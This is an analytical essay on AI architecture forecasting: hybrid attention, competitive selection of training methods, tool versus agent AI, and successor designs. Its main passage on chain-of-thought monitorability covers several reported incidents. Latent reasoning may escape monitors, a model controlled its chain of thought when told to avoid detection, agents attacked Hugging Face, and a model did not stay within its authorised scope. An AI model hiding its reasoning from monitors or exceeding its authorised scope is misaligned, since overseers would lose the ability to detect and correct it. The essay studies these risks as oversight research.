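MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, tried the same kind of change and reversed it. Its earlier model MiniMax-Text-01 was a hybrid of full attention and a linear variant called Lightning Attention, but its M2 model of October 2025 uses full attention in every layer. Sun, who led M2's pretraining, writes that the hybrid had looked as good as full attention on the standard tests of the time, but at a larger scale it was clearly worse at multi-hop reasoning (combining several separate facts). MiniMax built new tests for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to match full attention, but Sun didn't trust those tests to predict results at a still larger scale.

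Sun also gives practical reasons. Many linear-attention designs are limited by how fast a GPU can read data from memory, so much of its computing power goes unused. They are also more sensitive to rounding, and developers had not yet adapted two common cost-saving techniques to them: reusing stored results when many requests begin with the same text, and having a quick method draft tokens for the full model to check. These problems fit the arguments of Hooker and Arthur. Nearly everyone uses full attention, so it has good software, which gives developers a reason to keep using it. Sun thought all of these problems could be solved, and expected the cheaper methods to become worthwhile as texts got longer and GPU growth slowed.

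The company's technical report, *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), describes the loss from linear attention only in words, so outsiders can't tell how large it was. It does give figures for another hybrid, which replaced some full attention with sliding-window attention.

| Test | Full attention | Sliding-window hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU: general knowledge | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| RULER: finding the commonest words in 32,000 tokens | 99.0 | 99.0 |
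| The same task in 128,000 tokens | 90.0 | 72.0 |
| Translation learned from material in the prompt | 44.8 | 27.2 |

The test put the hybrid at a disadvantage because MiniMax converted a model that it had already begun to pretrain with full attention. Sun writes that some of the model's long-range attention patterns had formed early and hardly changed afterwards. A company that starts from its existing models will therefore see a new architecture at its worst, which helps established architectures keep their lead. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, reports the opposite result: sliding-window hybrids matched or beat full attention once the model could learn to give unneeded tokens almost no weight. Sun says that the lack of this ability did not cause MiniMax's trouble, and neither company has published a test that settles why their results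 differ.

The return to full attention didn't last. VentureBeat's *MiniMax teases upcoming M3 model with new sparse attention mechanism* reported that the next series would use sparse attention, in which each token attends only to selected earlier tokens. Sparse attention can keep every earlier token available, so it is less likely than a running summary to lose an exact detail. A forecaster who took M2 as proof that full attention was permanent would have been wrong within a year.

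### Which architectures open models use

Sebastian Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* gives a rough count of the choices developers have made. A copy from early September 2026 describes 101 models, and a model can appear in more than one category.

| Mechanism | Models |
|---|---|
| Sliding-window layers mixed with full or global attention | 27 |
| Linear-attention hybrids (Gated DeltaNet, Lightning Attention and similar) | 15 |
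| Mamba or mLSTM layers, two kinds of recurrent layer | 7 |
| DeepSeek Sparse Attention | 6 |
| No self-attention at all | 1 |

The linear-attention and Mamba/mLSTM groups don't overlap, so 22 of the 101 models replace at least some attention with a running summary. Counting each model once, 57 use a running summary, sliding windows or some form of sparse attention. The gallery includes old models such as GPT-2, so the share among recent releases is probably higher.

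These numbers reflect few independent decisions. Eleven of the 15 linear-attention hybrids belong to the Qwen, Ling and Kimi families, and five of the seven models with Mamba or mLSTM layers are versions of Nvidia's Nemotron. If two or three companies changed their minds, as MiniMax did, the count could fall by half.

The hybrids also differ in how much attention they keep. Kimi Linear has 20 linear layers and 7 attention layers, close to Qwen3-Next's ratio, while Ling 2.5 has seven linear layers for each attention layer. Nemotron 3 Super has 40 Mamba-2 layers, 8 attention layers and 40 mixture-of-experts layers. The mixture-of-experts layers process each token separately, so only a sixth of the layers that mix information between tokens use attention. Under Manifold's rule for the first AGI, Qwen3-Next would probably count as a transformer and Nemotron 3 Super would not, because it has state-space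 layers, even though both models have replaced most of their attention with a fixed-size summary.

Only one model in the gallery, xLSTM 7B, has no self-attention. This pattern only partly fits Arthur's theory, in which adopters must choose either A or B, so a newcomer may never get started. But a developer can replace three of every four layers and keep the rest of the transformer, along with most of its software and training methods. The newcomer then benefits from the leader's head start. A forecaster should expect partial replacements to arrive sooner than complete ones, and an architecture that can't be mixed with attention to face a much higher barrier.

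The gallery omits the leading closed models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-6, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, whose developers have mostly not disclosed their designs. It does include open models from OpenAI and Google, GPT-OSS and Gemma, which mix sliding windows with full attention, but a company may build its best model differently. The omission could bias the count in either direction, because the richest developers can best afford full attention but also serve the most users and would save the most by replacing it. So 22 in 101 is a poor estimate of the chance that the leading model is a hybrid.

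## How competition between developers selects training methods

A count of models on one date doesn't show which designs are gaining share. Competition can change a design's share because developers with a better or cheaper method win customers, and because their rivals copy the method. Neither requires anyone to choose a direction for the whole field, so a design may spread even if most developers would prefer that it didn't.

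### A simple model of selection

The model here is an illustration with invented numbers. Two designs compete, and the odds of the newer one are its share of all models divided by its rival's share. Each generation of models multiplies those odds by the newer design's advantage, w. After n generations,

p_n / (1 − p_n) = wⁿ × p_0 / (1 − p_0)

where p_0 is the newer design's starting share and p_n is its share after n generations. A share of 10% means odds of 1 to 9. If w is 1.5, the odds after five generations are 1.5⁵/9, or 0.84, which is a share of 46%. After six generations the share is 56%.

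A rule that multiplies w by two thirds lowers it to 1, which removes the design's advantage and stops its spread without a ban. A milder rule that multiplies w by 0.8 only slows the spread, and the design then takes about 12 generations to reach half of all models.

| Generations | No rule | Rule for all developers | Rule for half the developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 20% | 10% | 15% |
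| 4 | 36% | 10% | 23% |
| 6 | 56% | 10% | 33% |
| 10 | 87% | 10% | 48% |

The table is for the rule that lowers w to 1. The last column assumes that customers don't move between the two halves of the developers.

The advantage w covers everything that leads developers to adopt a design, including its performance, its running costs and how easily they can copy it. A forecaster could estimate w from the design's share at two dates. For example, a rise from 10% to 30% over three generations implies a w of about 1.57.

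A constant w is a strong simplification, since in Arthur's account of lock-in a technology's advantage grows as more people adopt it. The model also can't explain how a design gets started, because a design that nobody uses has odds of zero, which stay zero when multiplied by any w. The first large developer to adopt a design therefore changes the forecast for everyone else.

### How quickly rivals copied R1

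DeepSeek published R1's method but not its training data or some of the settings. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reviews attempts to reproduce R1 over roughly the next three months. Many groups took the shortcut of distillation, fine-tuning a smaller model on R1's correct solutions to mathematics and programming problems.

The Light-R1 project started with a million mathematics problems and kept those that a small model usually failed to solve. It fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on more than 70,000 correct solutions from DeepSeek's R1, then on about 3,000 harder examples. The resulting model scored 73.0% on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, about the same as DeepSeek's distilled model of that size (72.6%) but below the full R1.

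Repeating DeepSeek's reinforcement learning was harder than fine-tuning on R1's outputs. *How Difficulty-Aware Staged Reinforcement Learning Enhances LLMs' Reasoning Capabilities* (2025) reports that the best AIME score by April 2025 among open models of about 7 billion parameters that followed R1-Zero's method was 43.3%. DeepSeek's model of that size, fine-tuned on R1's solutions, had scored 55.5%. A developer who wanted a good small model quickly therefore had a reason to fine-tune on R1's outputs instead of repeating the reinforcement learning.

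As with the open hybrids, there were fewer independent decisions than models, because most of these models depend on one teacher. They can also share the teacher's faults. Zhang and colleagues found that many of the training sets drew on the same collections of problems and several contained questions from MATH500, a standard test. Only Light-R1 and one other project explicitly reported removing test questions from their data. Light-R1 also scored 64.3% on the 2025 AIME, so its result doesn't depend on the older competition alone.

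The copies spread a way of reasoning without changing the architecture, because their developers started from existing Qwen transformers. A method that works on models developers already have should spread faster than one that requires them to pretrain new models.

### Avoiding large bets on untried designs

As Alexander argued in Astral Codex Ten, leading developers have little reason to risk a new paradigm while the current one still improves. Suppose a large training run with the familiar design reliably yields a gain of 10 units, while an untried design has a one-in-five chance of yielding 30 and otherwise yields nothing. The untried design yields 6 units on average, so the developer stays with the familiar one. If the familiar design's gain falls to 4 units, the untried design becomes the better choice, even though its average gain is still 6.

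Delay also puts a newcomer at a disadvantage. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra hardware, grows about tenfold a year. They get this by multiplying yearly factors of 1.5 for cheaper hardware, 2.5 for investment and 3 for algorithms. A new design that runs on the same chips also benefits from the hardware and the investment, but some algorithmic improvements help only the design they were developed for. A new design that matches its rival's efficiency today but needs a year to reach full scale could therefore be up to three times less efficient than its rival by then.

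Alexander argues from incentives and doesn't give a case in which a laboratory turned down a promising design for this reason. Rush's explanation of why he expected to lose his bet against transformers supports his argument, as does MiniMax's temporary return to full attention. But developers do change parts of a design that is still improving. Kahn (2026) reported in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future ...* that OpenAI had used "recurrent depth" in part of GPT-6 Astra, its newest model. This technique sends a token through the same group of layers several times. Kahn cites studies in which such models matched standard transformers with 50% to 90% less computing power. A saving of that size could make up for a year's delay, and changing only part of the network limits what the developer loses if the idea fails.

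### Services and agents

Customers influence training methods through what they pay for. Before chatbots, two writers disagreed about whether customers would pay for AI systems that act on their own.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested in 2011 that advanced AI could take the form of a tool. A tool AI works out an answer and leaves the action to a person, just as a map program suggests a route and leaves the driving to the user. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), Gwern Branwen replied that agents, which carry out the action themselves, would outcompete tools.

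Gwern's economic argument is that human checks cause delay. Suppose a job takes ten minutes of an AI's time and ten minutes of a person's time to check. Removing the person cuts the job from 20 minutes to 10. If the AI then becomes ten times as fast, the job takes 11 minutes with the person and one minute without. The faster the AI gets, the more a company gains by removing the check. His example is chess played by people and computers together. People at first chose most of the moves, but by about 2007 human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

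He also argued that agents would be more intelligent than tools. An agent can choose which data to learn from, how long to compute, and when to use other software. It can also answer without acting, so an agent with enough experience to learn when acting is useless should do at least as well as a tool.

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) expected AI to develop into something like an economy of services. Each service would perform a bounded task, such as developing new services. Agents would be one class of product among others, and progress wouldn't depend on them. He titled one chapter "AGI agents offer no compelling value" and argued in another that competition gives companies little incentive to hand strategic decisions to AI. He thought developers would best achieve broad abilities by combining components that each did one thing well.

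By 2026, developers were selling AI systems that take actions. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra describes tests of how the model browses the web and works in professional computer environments, and one simulation used more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks. OpenAI monitors every external use of Astra that involves tools, which implies that the model does more than give advice. Genewein and colleagues mention AI work that translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. They chose that example for its scale, so it doesn't show how common such work is.

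Gwern was therefore right about the direction of demand. His argument about intelligence has a more mixed record. Today's agents still start from pretraining on text that the model neither chose nor influenced by its actions, but the growth of the later training stages since R1 fits his view better.

Drexler expected narrow components, but one general model now translates, writes programs and operates a browser. His claim about strategic decisions is still open. A system that spends two weeks rewriting a program in another programming language and then stops is an agent in Gwern's sense and performs a bounded service in Drexler's. Neither gave probabilities or dates, so nobody can score their forecasts against each other.

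Drexler also argued that people could guide and monitor AI research without taking part in every step. OpenAI's monitoring in 2026 works roughly this way. Automated systems check the model's activity and are designed to raise an alert within 30 minutes, and people investigate only the most serious cases. If this oversight works, a company can gain much of the speed that Gwern described without giving up supervision. Such oversight works much better when the monitors can read the model's reasoning.

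### Why written reasoning is useful and fragile

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and other organisations argued that written reasoning gives developers an unusual opportunity to catch misbehaviour. A second AI system can read a model's chain of thought and flag signs that the model intends to do something harmful, sometimes before it acts.

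The main argument that models must do some of their reasoning in text on hard tasks follows from the transformer's structure. While a transformer processes a token, information passes only upwards through its layers. To use a late layer's result in an early layer, the model has to write a token and read it back. A model with 60 layers can therefore do at most about 60 layers' worth of dependent steps before it must write a token. Hard tasks need more steps than that, so some of the reasoning has to pass through the text. People can usually read that text because the model learned in pretraining to use words much as people do.

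Models also tend to write out reasoning when they don't need to. That helps a monitor, but further training could remove this tendency. Even on hard tasks, the written reasoning may omit the part that matters. Korbak and colleagues recommend monitoring as an additional safeguard and warn against treating a harmless-looking chain of thought as proof of safety.

They describe several ways in which developers could lose this safeguard without intending to:

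- Reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer gives a model no reason to keep its reasoning readable, and more of it could lead the text away from ordinary language.
- Rewards for how the reasoning looks could make it a less accurate record of how the model reached its answer.
- Rewards for the final output can have a similar effect, because the same parameters usually produce the output and the reasoning.
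- A new architecture could let the model reason in its internal numbers, which is known as latent reasoning.

OpenAI found in a study that models which think for longer tend to be easier to monitor, and that reinforcement learning at the scale of the time did not seem to make models much harder to monitor. A smaller model that reasoned for longer could match the performance of a larger one that reasoned briefly, and was easier to monitor, but it needed more computation to run. OpenAI calls the extra cost a "monitorability tax". A developer that pays it has higher costs than a rival that doesn't, and customers who compare only price and performance won't reward it for having a model that is easier to monitor.

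Recurrent depth changes the structural argument. If a 60-layer model sends each token through a block of 20 layers four times instead of once, it does 120 layers' worth of steps before it has to write anything, so it can do more tasks without writing out its reasoning. The model may still produce a chain of thought, so a forecaster who asks only whether a future system will write out its reasoning would miss the change. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes measuring legibility (whether a reader can follow the text) and coverage (how much of the necessary reasoning the text contains), which come closer to what a forecaster needs.

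The risk of copying gives developers another motive to adopt latent reasoning. American companies accuse Chinese rivals of training on reasoning from American models, and Kahn notes that partly hidden reasoning makes a model harder to imitate. The success of the R1 copies shows why a developer might worry. But a developer can also hide the reasoning text from customers while keeping it available to its own monitors, so this motive alone needn't lead to latent reasoning.

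### The forecast of latent reasoning and Astra

In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, a fictional leading developer adopts latent reasoning in March 2027 because it lets a model pass on more information. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most 16.6 bits, while the numbers inside a model can carry far more.

As of October 2026, the forecast looks right about the direction, but the rest is unresolved. In the scenario, the model carries its internal numbers forward from token to token, so a long plan need never appear as text. The looped transformers that Kahn describes repeat some steps within each token before moving to the next. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had limited its use of the technique to keep Astra's reasoning legible. OpenAI has promised more details of the architecture, and until it publishes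 them, outsiders can't tell how much of the reasoning is unwritten.

OpenAI reported on 3 September 2026 that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's safety documentation, as quoted by Gizmodo, describes a "substantial decrease" in monitorability. *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, which OpenAI published in March, had presented this difficulty as reassuring. OpenAI then found that Astra could control its chain of thought better than Sol. The findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to avoid detection. OpenAI also found Astra less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions.

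These results don't show that recurrent depth caused the decline, since Astra and Sol also differ in training. Pachocki expects monitoring to become harder for reasons unrelated to architecture. If he is right, a forecaster who watches only for latent reasoning will miss part of the loss of monitorability.

As a safeguard in training, developers can keep a model's reasoning away from the graders, the models whose scores determine the reward. Training is less likely to teach a model to disguise its reasoning if tidy reasoning never earns a reward. OpenAI treats breaches of this separation as accidents, and it disclosed that some graders had read the reasoning during the training of recent models. OpenAI's analysis presented evidence that the mistake had not damaged monitorability, and Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly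 agreed. Keeping the separation is a smaller sacrifice for developers than giving up a more efficient architecture, so competition should put less pressure on it.

Several safety researchers told Kahn that they worried more about the precedent than about Astra itself. In the selection model, Astra's release raises the design's share above zero, and any advantage the design has can then take effect. Kokotajlo replied to Pachocki that others might go further even if OpenAI didn't, and asked him to lead work on an industry standard with precise technical specifications. Both men had signed the 2025 paper, which recommended that developers consider monitorability before adopting a new architecture but didn't commit anyone to rejecting one.

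### Pauses and a shelved release

Incidents in 2026 gave developers reasons to accept higher costs. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company suspended internal access to a model built for long tasks after the model failed in ways that earlier tests had not detected. OpenAI restored limited access after adding new tests and monitoring.

OpenAI went further after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release. The company's largest planned reinforcement-learning run stayed on hold longer, until 28 August according to its later account, *Path to Astra*. OpenAI also stopped research runs in which its leading models could execute code or use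 tools connected to the internet, then resumed the runs as they met stricter rules.

These measures mostly affected training that lets models act and hardly affected pretraining, so they temporarily made the former more burdensome relative to the latter. Two weeks is only about 8% of a six-month generation, though, and the lasting requirements probably matter more. OpenAI now requires stronger isolation for programs that models write, and it monitors all reinforcement learning that gives tools to models at least as capable as Sol. It estimates that this monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computation being monitored.

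A pause by one company may also have little effect on the use of its training method. If its rivals use the same method and keep training, they gain customers and the method's overall share stays the same. Shelving a release may have similarly little effect. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had dropped plans to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. That decision selected against a behaviour, but it would select against a training method only if OpenAI traced the behaviour to that method and changed it.

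Monitoring gives developers their own reason to keep reasoning legible. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, told Kahn that reading chains of thought was one of the only ways OpenAI and outside evaluators could reconstruct the Hugging Face attack. A company that can't explain an incident may have to keep its models offline longer. OpenAI has also released data and code from its monitorability tests so that other developers can report comparable results, which would let customers and regulators see how much monitorability a cheaper design gives up.

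### What law can change

The law already affects how developers document risks. OpenAI (2026) published a governance framework in May to show how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The framework covers released models and, in some cases, models OpenAI uses internally, where the concern is that they might get around oversight. In September, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) set out OpenAI's support for mandatory national safety rules based on a model's capabilities, and for state laws until Congress acts.

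A rule based on capabilities treats two equally capable models alike, even if one reasons in readable text and the other doesn't. Such a rule leaves w unchanged unless the readable model can meet the requirements more cheaply. For example, a flat requirement to spend 20% more on monitoring would raise both models' costs by the same proportion. If the unreadable model costs half as much to run, and running costs are all that matter to developers, a rule would have to double that model's costs to cancel its advantage. At the upper end of the savings Kahn reports, the rule would have to multiply them by ten.

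A rule could do this indirectly by requiring developers to show, before release, that they can detect dangerous behaviour. Readable reasoning would make this easier to show, and a developer with an opaque model would have to find other evidence or delay the release. The rule would still allow latent reasoning if researchers found another way to monitor it.

Gwern acknowledged in 2016 that regulation and fear of rare disasters might slow or even stop the adoption of agents, but he expected the commercial pressure to remain. Developers would face the same pressure if only some countries adopted a rule on reasoning. With half the developers exempt, the design in the illustration still reaches 33% after six generations, and it would spread faster if customers moved to the exempt developers for lower prices.

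## Designs proposed as successors and what has been forecast for them

Sarma and colleagues sort expert views on AGI into three groups. Scaling maximalists expect current designs to reach AGI by the late 2020s or early 2030s with more computing power and small improvements. Advocates of a paradigm shift think AGI needs new ideas. Among them, those who think targeted changes would be enough expect AGI in the mid-2030s to 2040s, and those who see fundamental limits in deep learning expect it in the 2050s or later. Economic sceptics may accept an early date for AGI but doubt that it will change the economy quickly.

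The economic sceptics don't propose a design. Their best evidence is that American factories took two to four decades to turn electricity into productivity gains across the sector. If AI spreads as slowly, developers will earn less and have less to spend on training, which would favour designs that are cheap to build and run.

The Manifold market *Are Transformers “the last technology to do all of ML” (before AGI)?* divided the possibilities much as the other two groups do. It gave 7% to transformers being enough, 50% to breakthroughs that build on transformers, 5% to another kind of large model, and 38% to a paradigm shift such as LeCun's. Only nine people had traded on it, so the numbers are little more than a rough indication of opinion.

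### Continued scaling

Of the proposals, continued scaling would change current designs the least. Developers would keep pretraining transformers on text, use more of their compute for reinforcement learning, and let models reason for longer. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in October 2024 that powerful AI could come as early as 2026. In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. In January 2026 Amodei predicted that models would match Nobel laureates in several fields within one to two years.

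Supporters of scaling argue that scaling laws have held over several orders of magnitude, and they see no reason in principle why the laws should fail at any particular size. Critics reply that a lower prediction error doesn't show that a model can handle unfamiliar problems. They also expect developers to use up the stock of high-quality public text between 2026 and 2032. Sarma and colleagues suggest watching whether training runs that cost $10 billion or more produce models that improve on new kinds of task as well as on benchmarks.

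Predictions that scaling was about to fail have done badly so far. *Shots on Goal*, a personal survey of routes to AGI by fchaubard, declared scaling dead after the disappointing launch of GPT-5. *METR Time Horizons* expected progress to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable part of computing budgets. In November 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had before October 2025. A slowdown could still come in 2027. The speed-up also doesn't straightforwardly support scaling, because METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused it.

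### Models that keep learning

The main obstacle to continual learning is catastrophic forgetting. A neural network stores everything it has learned in the same weights, so training it on something new can overwrite what it learned before. Developers currently avoid the problem by freezing the model's weights and either giving it notes to consult or adding small trainable layers. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer, compares those layers to sticky notes in a cookbook, which work for changing a recipe but can't turn the book into a motorcycle manual.

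Google has tried two designs in which some parts of a model change more than others. Titans, from December 2024, runs a small memory network beside the main model. The memory network updates its weights when the input is surprising, while the main model stays frozen. Nested Learning, from November 2025, lets different parts of a network learn at different speeds, so that fast parts handle the immediate context and deep layers hardly change. According to IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory*, Google's prototype, Hope, predicted text better than a standard transformer. Gabe Goodhart, an AI architect at IBM, said the results did not solve forgetting.

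Forecasters disagree about how soon continual learning will be solved. In June 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called the lack of it a major bottleneck and predicted that developers wouldn't solve it within the next few years. In August Amodei said there was some evidence that the problem was easier than it seemed. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, then predicted that it would be "solved in a satisfying way" in 2026. Nobody defined a satisfying solution, but Douglas was probably too early, since Genewein and colleagues still listed continual learning among the missing ingredients in 2026.

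Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI doubts that the problem needs solving. He expects larger models with better access to notes to become indistinguishable from people who learn on the job.

### Recurrence and text diffusion

Supporters of deeply recurrent models, which reuse their layers, expect them to do more computation with fewer parameters and to think without putting every intermediate result into words. The idea moved from research prototypes to a leading product about 17 months after the *AI 2027* scenario appeared, when Astra partly adopted recurrent depth. Nobody has confirmed that any leading model uses the scenario's more radical version, which passes internal numbers from one token to the next.

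A text diffusion model starts with a block of masked tokens and fills in many positions at once, over several passes, rather than writing from left to right. It might need 50 passes to write 1,000 tokens, while an ordinary model needs 1,000. But each pass covers the whole block, so computation falls by less than the number of passes does. Because the model can use the text on both sides of a gap, it may also be better at editing.

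Google DeepMind showed an experimental text diffusion model in May 2025, and the start-up Inception Labs sells one. LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter diffusion model that Chinese researchers released in February 2025, did about as well as an ordinary open model of the same size on many tests. It also beat GPT-4o at supplying the previous line of a poem, a task that left-to-right models find hard. These results show that text diffusion works at moderate size, but not that it would keep up with the largest models after as much reinforcement learning.

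The Manifold market lists diffusion as a non-transformer, but LLaDA, a diffusion model, is a transformer trained with a different objective. A forecaster who expects diffusion to succeed could therefore reasonably choose either of two answers.

### LeCun's world models

LeCun proposes a larger change, to what the model predicts. In his Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), an encoder f turns an observation x, such as a video frame, into a short list of numbers that describes it. A predictor g then estimates the description of a later observation, y. In simplified form, training minimises

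‖g(f(x)) − f(y)‖² + λR

The first term is the prediction error. Minimising it alone can produce a useless encoder that gives every frame the same description, which makes the predictions perfect. The second term, R, penalises that solution, with weight λ. A JEPA model can leave out the leaves on a tree and keep the car in front of them, whereas a model that predicts pixels has to predict how each leaf will move.

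Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* divides LeCun's plan into two bets, one on world models, which learn by observation how actions lead to consequences, and one on reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions in the model before taking them in reality. The best argument for the plan is how little experience people need to learn. A learner driver in Florida must log 50 supervised hours, or perhaps 1,500 miles at 30 miles an hour. Waymo's self-driving system has covered more than 200 million miles, over 130,000 times as many. The comparison somewhat overstates people's advantage, since a teenager has spent years watching objects move before learning to drive, but LeCun's point is that machines should acquire the same background first.

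LeCun said in October 2024 that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", and possibly much longer. He left Meta in late 2025 to start AMI Labs, and in July 2026 he was still calling large language models a dead end, according to Dina's *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026). AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion in March 2026. At that point it had no product or research results of its own, according to LeMagIT's *Modèles monde*. Its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, said that it was starting with fundamental research and wasn't the kind of start-up that could release a product in three months. He also predicted that within six months every company would call itself a world-model company to raise money, as Financial Express reported in *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*. An investor who expects to get back 20 times the money if the company succeeds breaks even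 at a 5% chance of success, so the investment doesn't imply that success is likely.

Research has produced modest results so far. A robot controlled by Meta's V-JEPA 2 moved objects that were not in the model's training data. VL-JEPA, a model with 1.6 billion parameters, reportedly matched the best vision-language models of about 2 billion parameters while using 2.85 times fewer decoding operations.

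A theorem of May 2026 gives conditions under which such a model learns the true state of the world. According to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun's World Model Earns a Formal Proof* (2026), David Klindt, LeCun and Randall Balestriero studied LeJEPA, a version with an extra term that pushes the descriptions towards a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution. They proved that it recovers hidden variables such as position and speed, up to a rotation, if those variables are also Gaussian. No other distribution gives this guarantee within the class of worlds they considered.

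They then tested it on images of a simulated two-jointed robot arm. When the training images covered the arm's positions evenly, the model's description accounted for about 95% of the variation in the true joint angles. When the images came from an agent pursuing a goal, it never accounted for more than 50%. This complicates LeCun's plan, because an agent trained by reinforcement learning collects its data while pursuing a goal. His two bets could conflict unless the agent also explores beyond what its goal requires. Current world models were brittle on a benchmark that the same group published within days of the proof.

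### Learning mainly from experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, and Richard Sutton predicted that data from agents' own interactions would eventually far exceed the human data used in training. The agents they proposed would learn from long streams of experience instead of short conversations. Their rewards would come from measurable effects in the world, such as a user's resting heart rate for a health assistant. The agents might also come to reason in forms unlike human language.

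Silver and Sutton argue that a system that imitates people can't get far beyond what people already know. Their main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that started from about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated 100 million more by trial and error. A proof checker is a nearly perfect source of reward. But *Shots on Goal* points out that outside mathematics, rewards are easy to specify wrongly, often arrive long after the action that earned them, and may take enormous numbers of trials to learn from.

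The growth of reinforcement learning since 2024 supports part of the forecast, but the leading models still start from human text, and at least one prominent supporter has lost confidence. Jerry Tworek, who ran the reasoning-model team at OpenAI, used to think large-scale reinforcement learning was the last missing piece. By August 2026, he thought it had not led to AGI, and he was working on a new architecture, according to 机器之心's *离开OpenAI和Google后，两位大模型核心负责人决定卷下一代架构* (2026). His experience was with pretrained models, so his change of view is weaker evidence against agents that learn throughout their lives.

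### Brain-like designs

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who wrote the LessWrong essay about a "brain in a box in a basement", expects AGI to come from a learning algorithm like the one in the human brain. He thinks most of the brain starts out knowing very little and learns continually, while older regions such as the brainstem supply innate rewards that steer the learning. Humans invented language, mathematics and science with nobody to imitate, and Byrnes takes this as evidence that this kind of algorithm can do things that language models can't.

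His most distinctive forecast is that once such a design does anything impressive, researchers might need no more than about 30 person-years of further work to reach superintelligence. Nobody had built his design by late 2026, but that is weak evidence against him, because under his theory, early versions would look unimpressive until shortly before superintelligence. The usual warning signs, such as steadily rising benchmark scores, might therefore not appear.

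Some brain-inspired systems already exist. Live Science's *New AI uses a fresh approach to reasoning that's potentially much cheaper* describes BDH-CQ, which the company Pathway presented in August 2026. BDH-CQ reasons in lists of numbers instead of words and solved almost 30% of ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, with only 150 million parameters. Its developers say it costs up to 11 times less to run than a leading OpenAI model. The largest language models solve far more of these puzzles, so BDH-CQ's advantage is efficiency. The result doesn't test Byrnes's theory, which depends on a particular system of learning and reward.

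### Deep learning combined with symbols

Sarma and colleagues place Marcus at the sceptical end of the second group. He wants to combine neural networks with symbolic methods. A program for multiplication works on numbers of any length because its rule refers to "any digit". A network that has learned from examples may multiply numbers of the lengths it has seen but fail on longer ones. In March 2022 Marcus wrote that deep learning was hitting a wall. Deep learning's progress since then is strong evidence against this, but his argument for adding symbols doesn't depend on that claim.

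Systems that combine neural networks with symbolic methods have done well. Language models now write programs and run them to get exact answers. Genewein and colleagues mention hundreds of mathematical manuscripts by an OpenAI system, many with proofs in Lean, a language in which a program checks every step by fixed rules. Marcus could call this a combination of neural and symbolic methods, and a scaling maximalist could reply that the network came up with the ideas and used Lean as a tool. A stricter version of his forecast would require symbols inside the system's own reasoning, as in program synthesis, where a network proposes pieces of code and a search assembles them into a solution. Such systems haven't displaced language models, partly because the number of possible programs grows so quickly with their length.

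### Which present findings would carry over

A finding carries over to a new design only if the design keeps the mechanism behind it. For each proposal, the table gives one finding that would probably carry over and one that probably would not. These entries are inferences from how the designs work, and experiments on prototypes could overturn them.

| Design | Finding that would probably still hold | Finding that probably would not |
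|---|---|---|
| Scaled transformers with more reinforcement learning | Researchers can read some concepts from a model's internal activations | Measured rates at which written reasoning reveals a harmful plan |
| Models that keep learning | Effects of pretraining data on the model as first released | A model that passed its safety tests will behave the same way months later |
| Deeply recurrent models | Models pick up biases from human text | Hard tasks force a model to write out its reasoning |
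| Text diffusion models | Fine-tuning on examples of refusals changes what a model refuses | Models that learn "A is B" often can't work back from B to A |
| LeCun's world models | Planners exploit mistakes in the goal they receive | Models take on human-like characters from the text they imitate |
| Learning mainly from experience | Agents exploit mistakes in their rewards | People can follow a model's reasoning because it resembles human writing |
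| Brain-like designs | Changing the reward changes what an agent learns to pursue | All copies of a model behave alike |
| Deep learning combined with symbols | Networks misjudge images unlike those in their training data | Error rates for arithmetic that a network does alone |

Findings about rewards remain relevant, because several of the proposed designs use more reinforcement learning than today's systems do. Findings that depend on frozen parameters or on imitation of human text are the most likely to stop applying. Goodhart said that AI developers rely on static weights to build trust: "If it worked yesterday, it should work today." With continual learning, a test result would be valid only for a limited time, because the weights would keep changing.

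Developers can also combine designs from different rows. A recurrent transformer that kept learning after release would belong to two rows, and the second finding in each might no longer hold for it, though it would still count in the Manifold market as a breakthrough that builds on transformers.

### AI systems as designers

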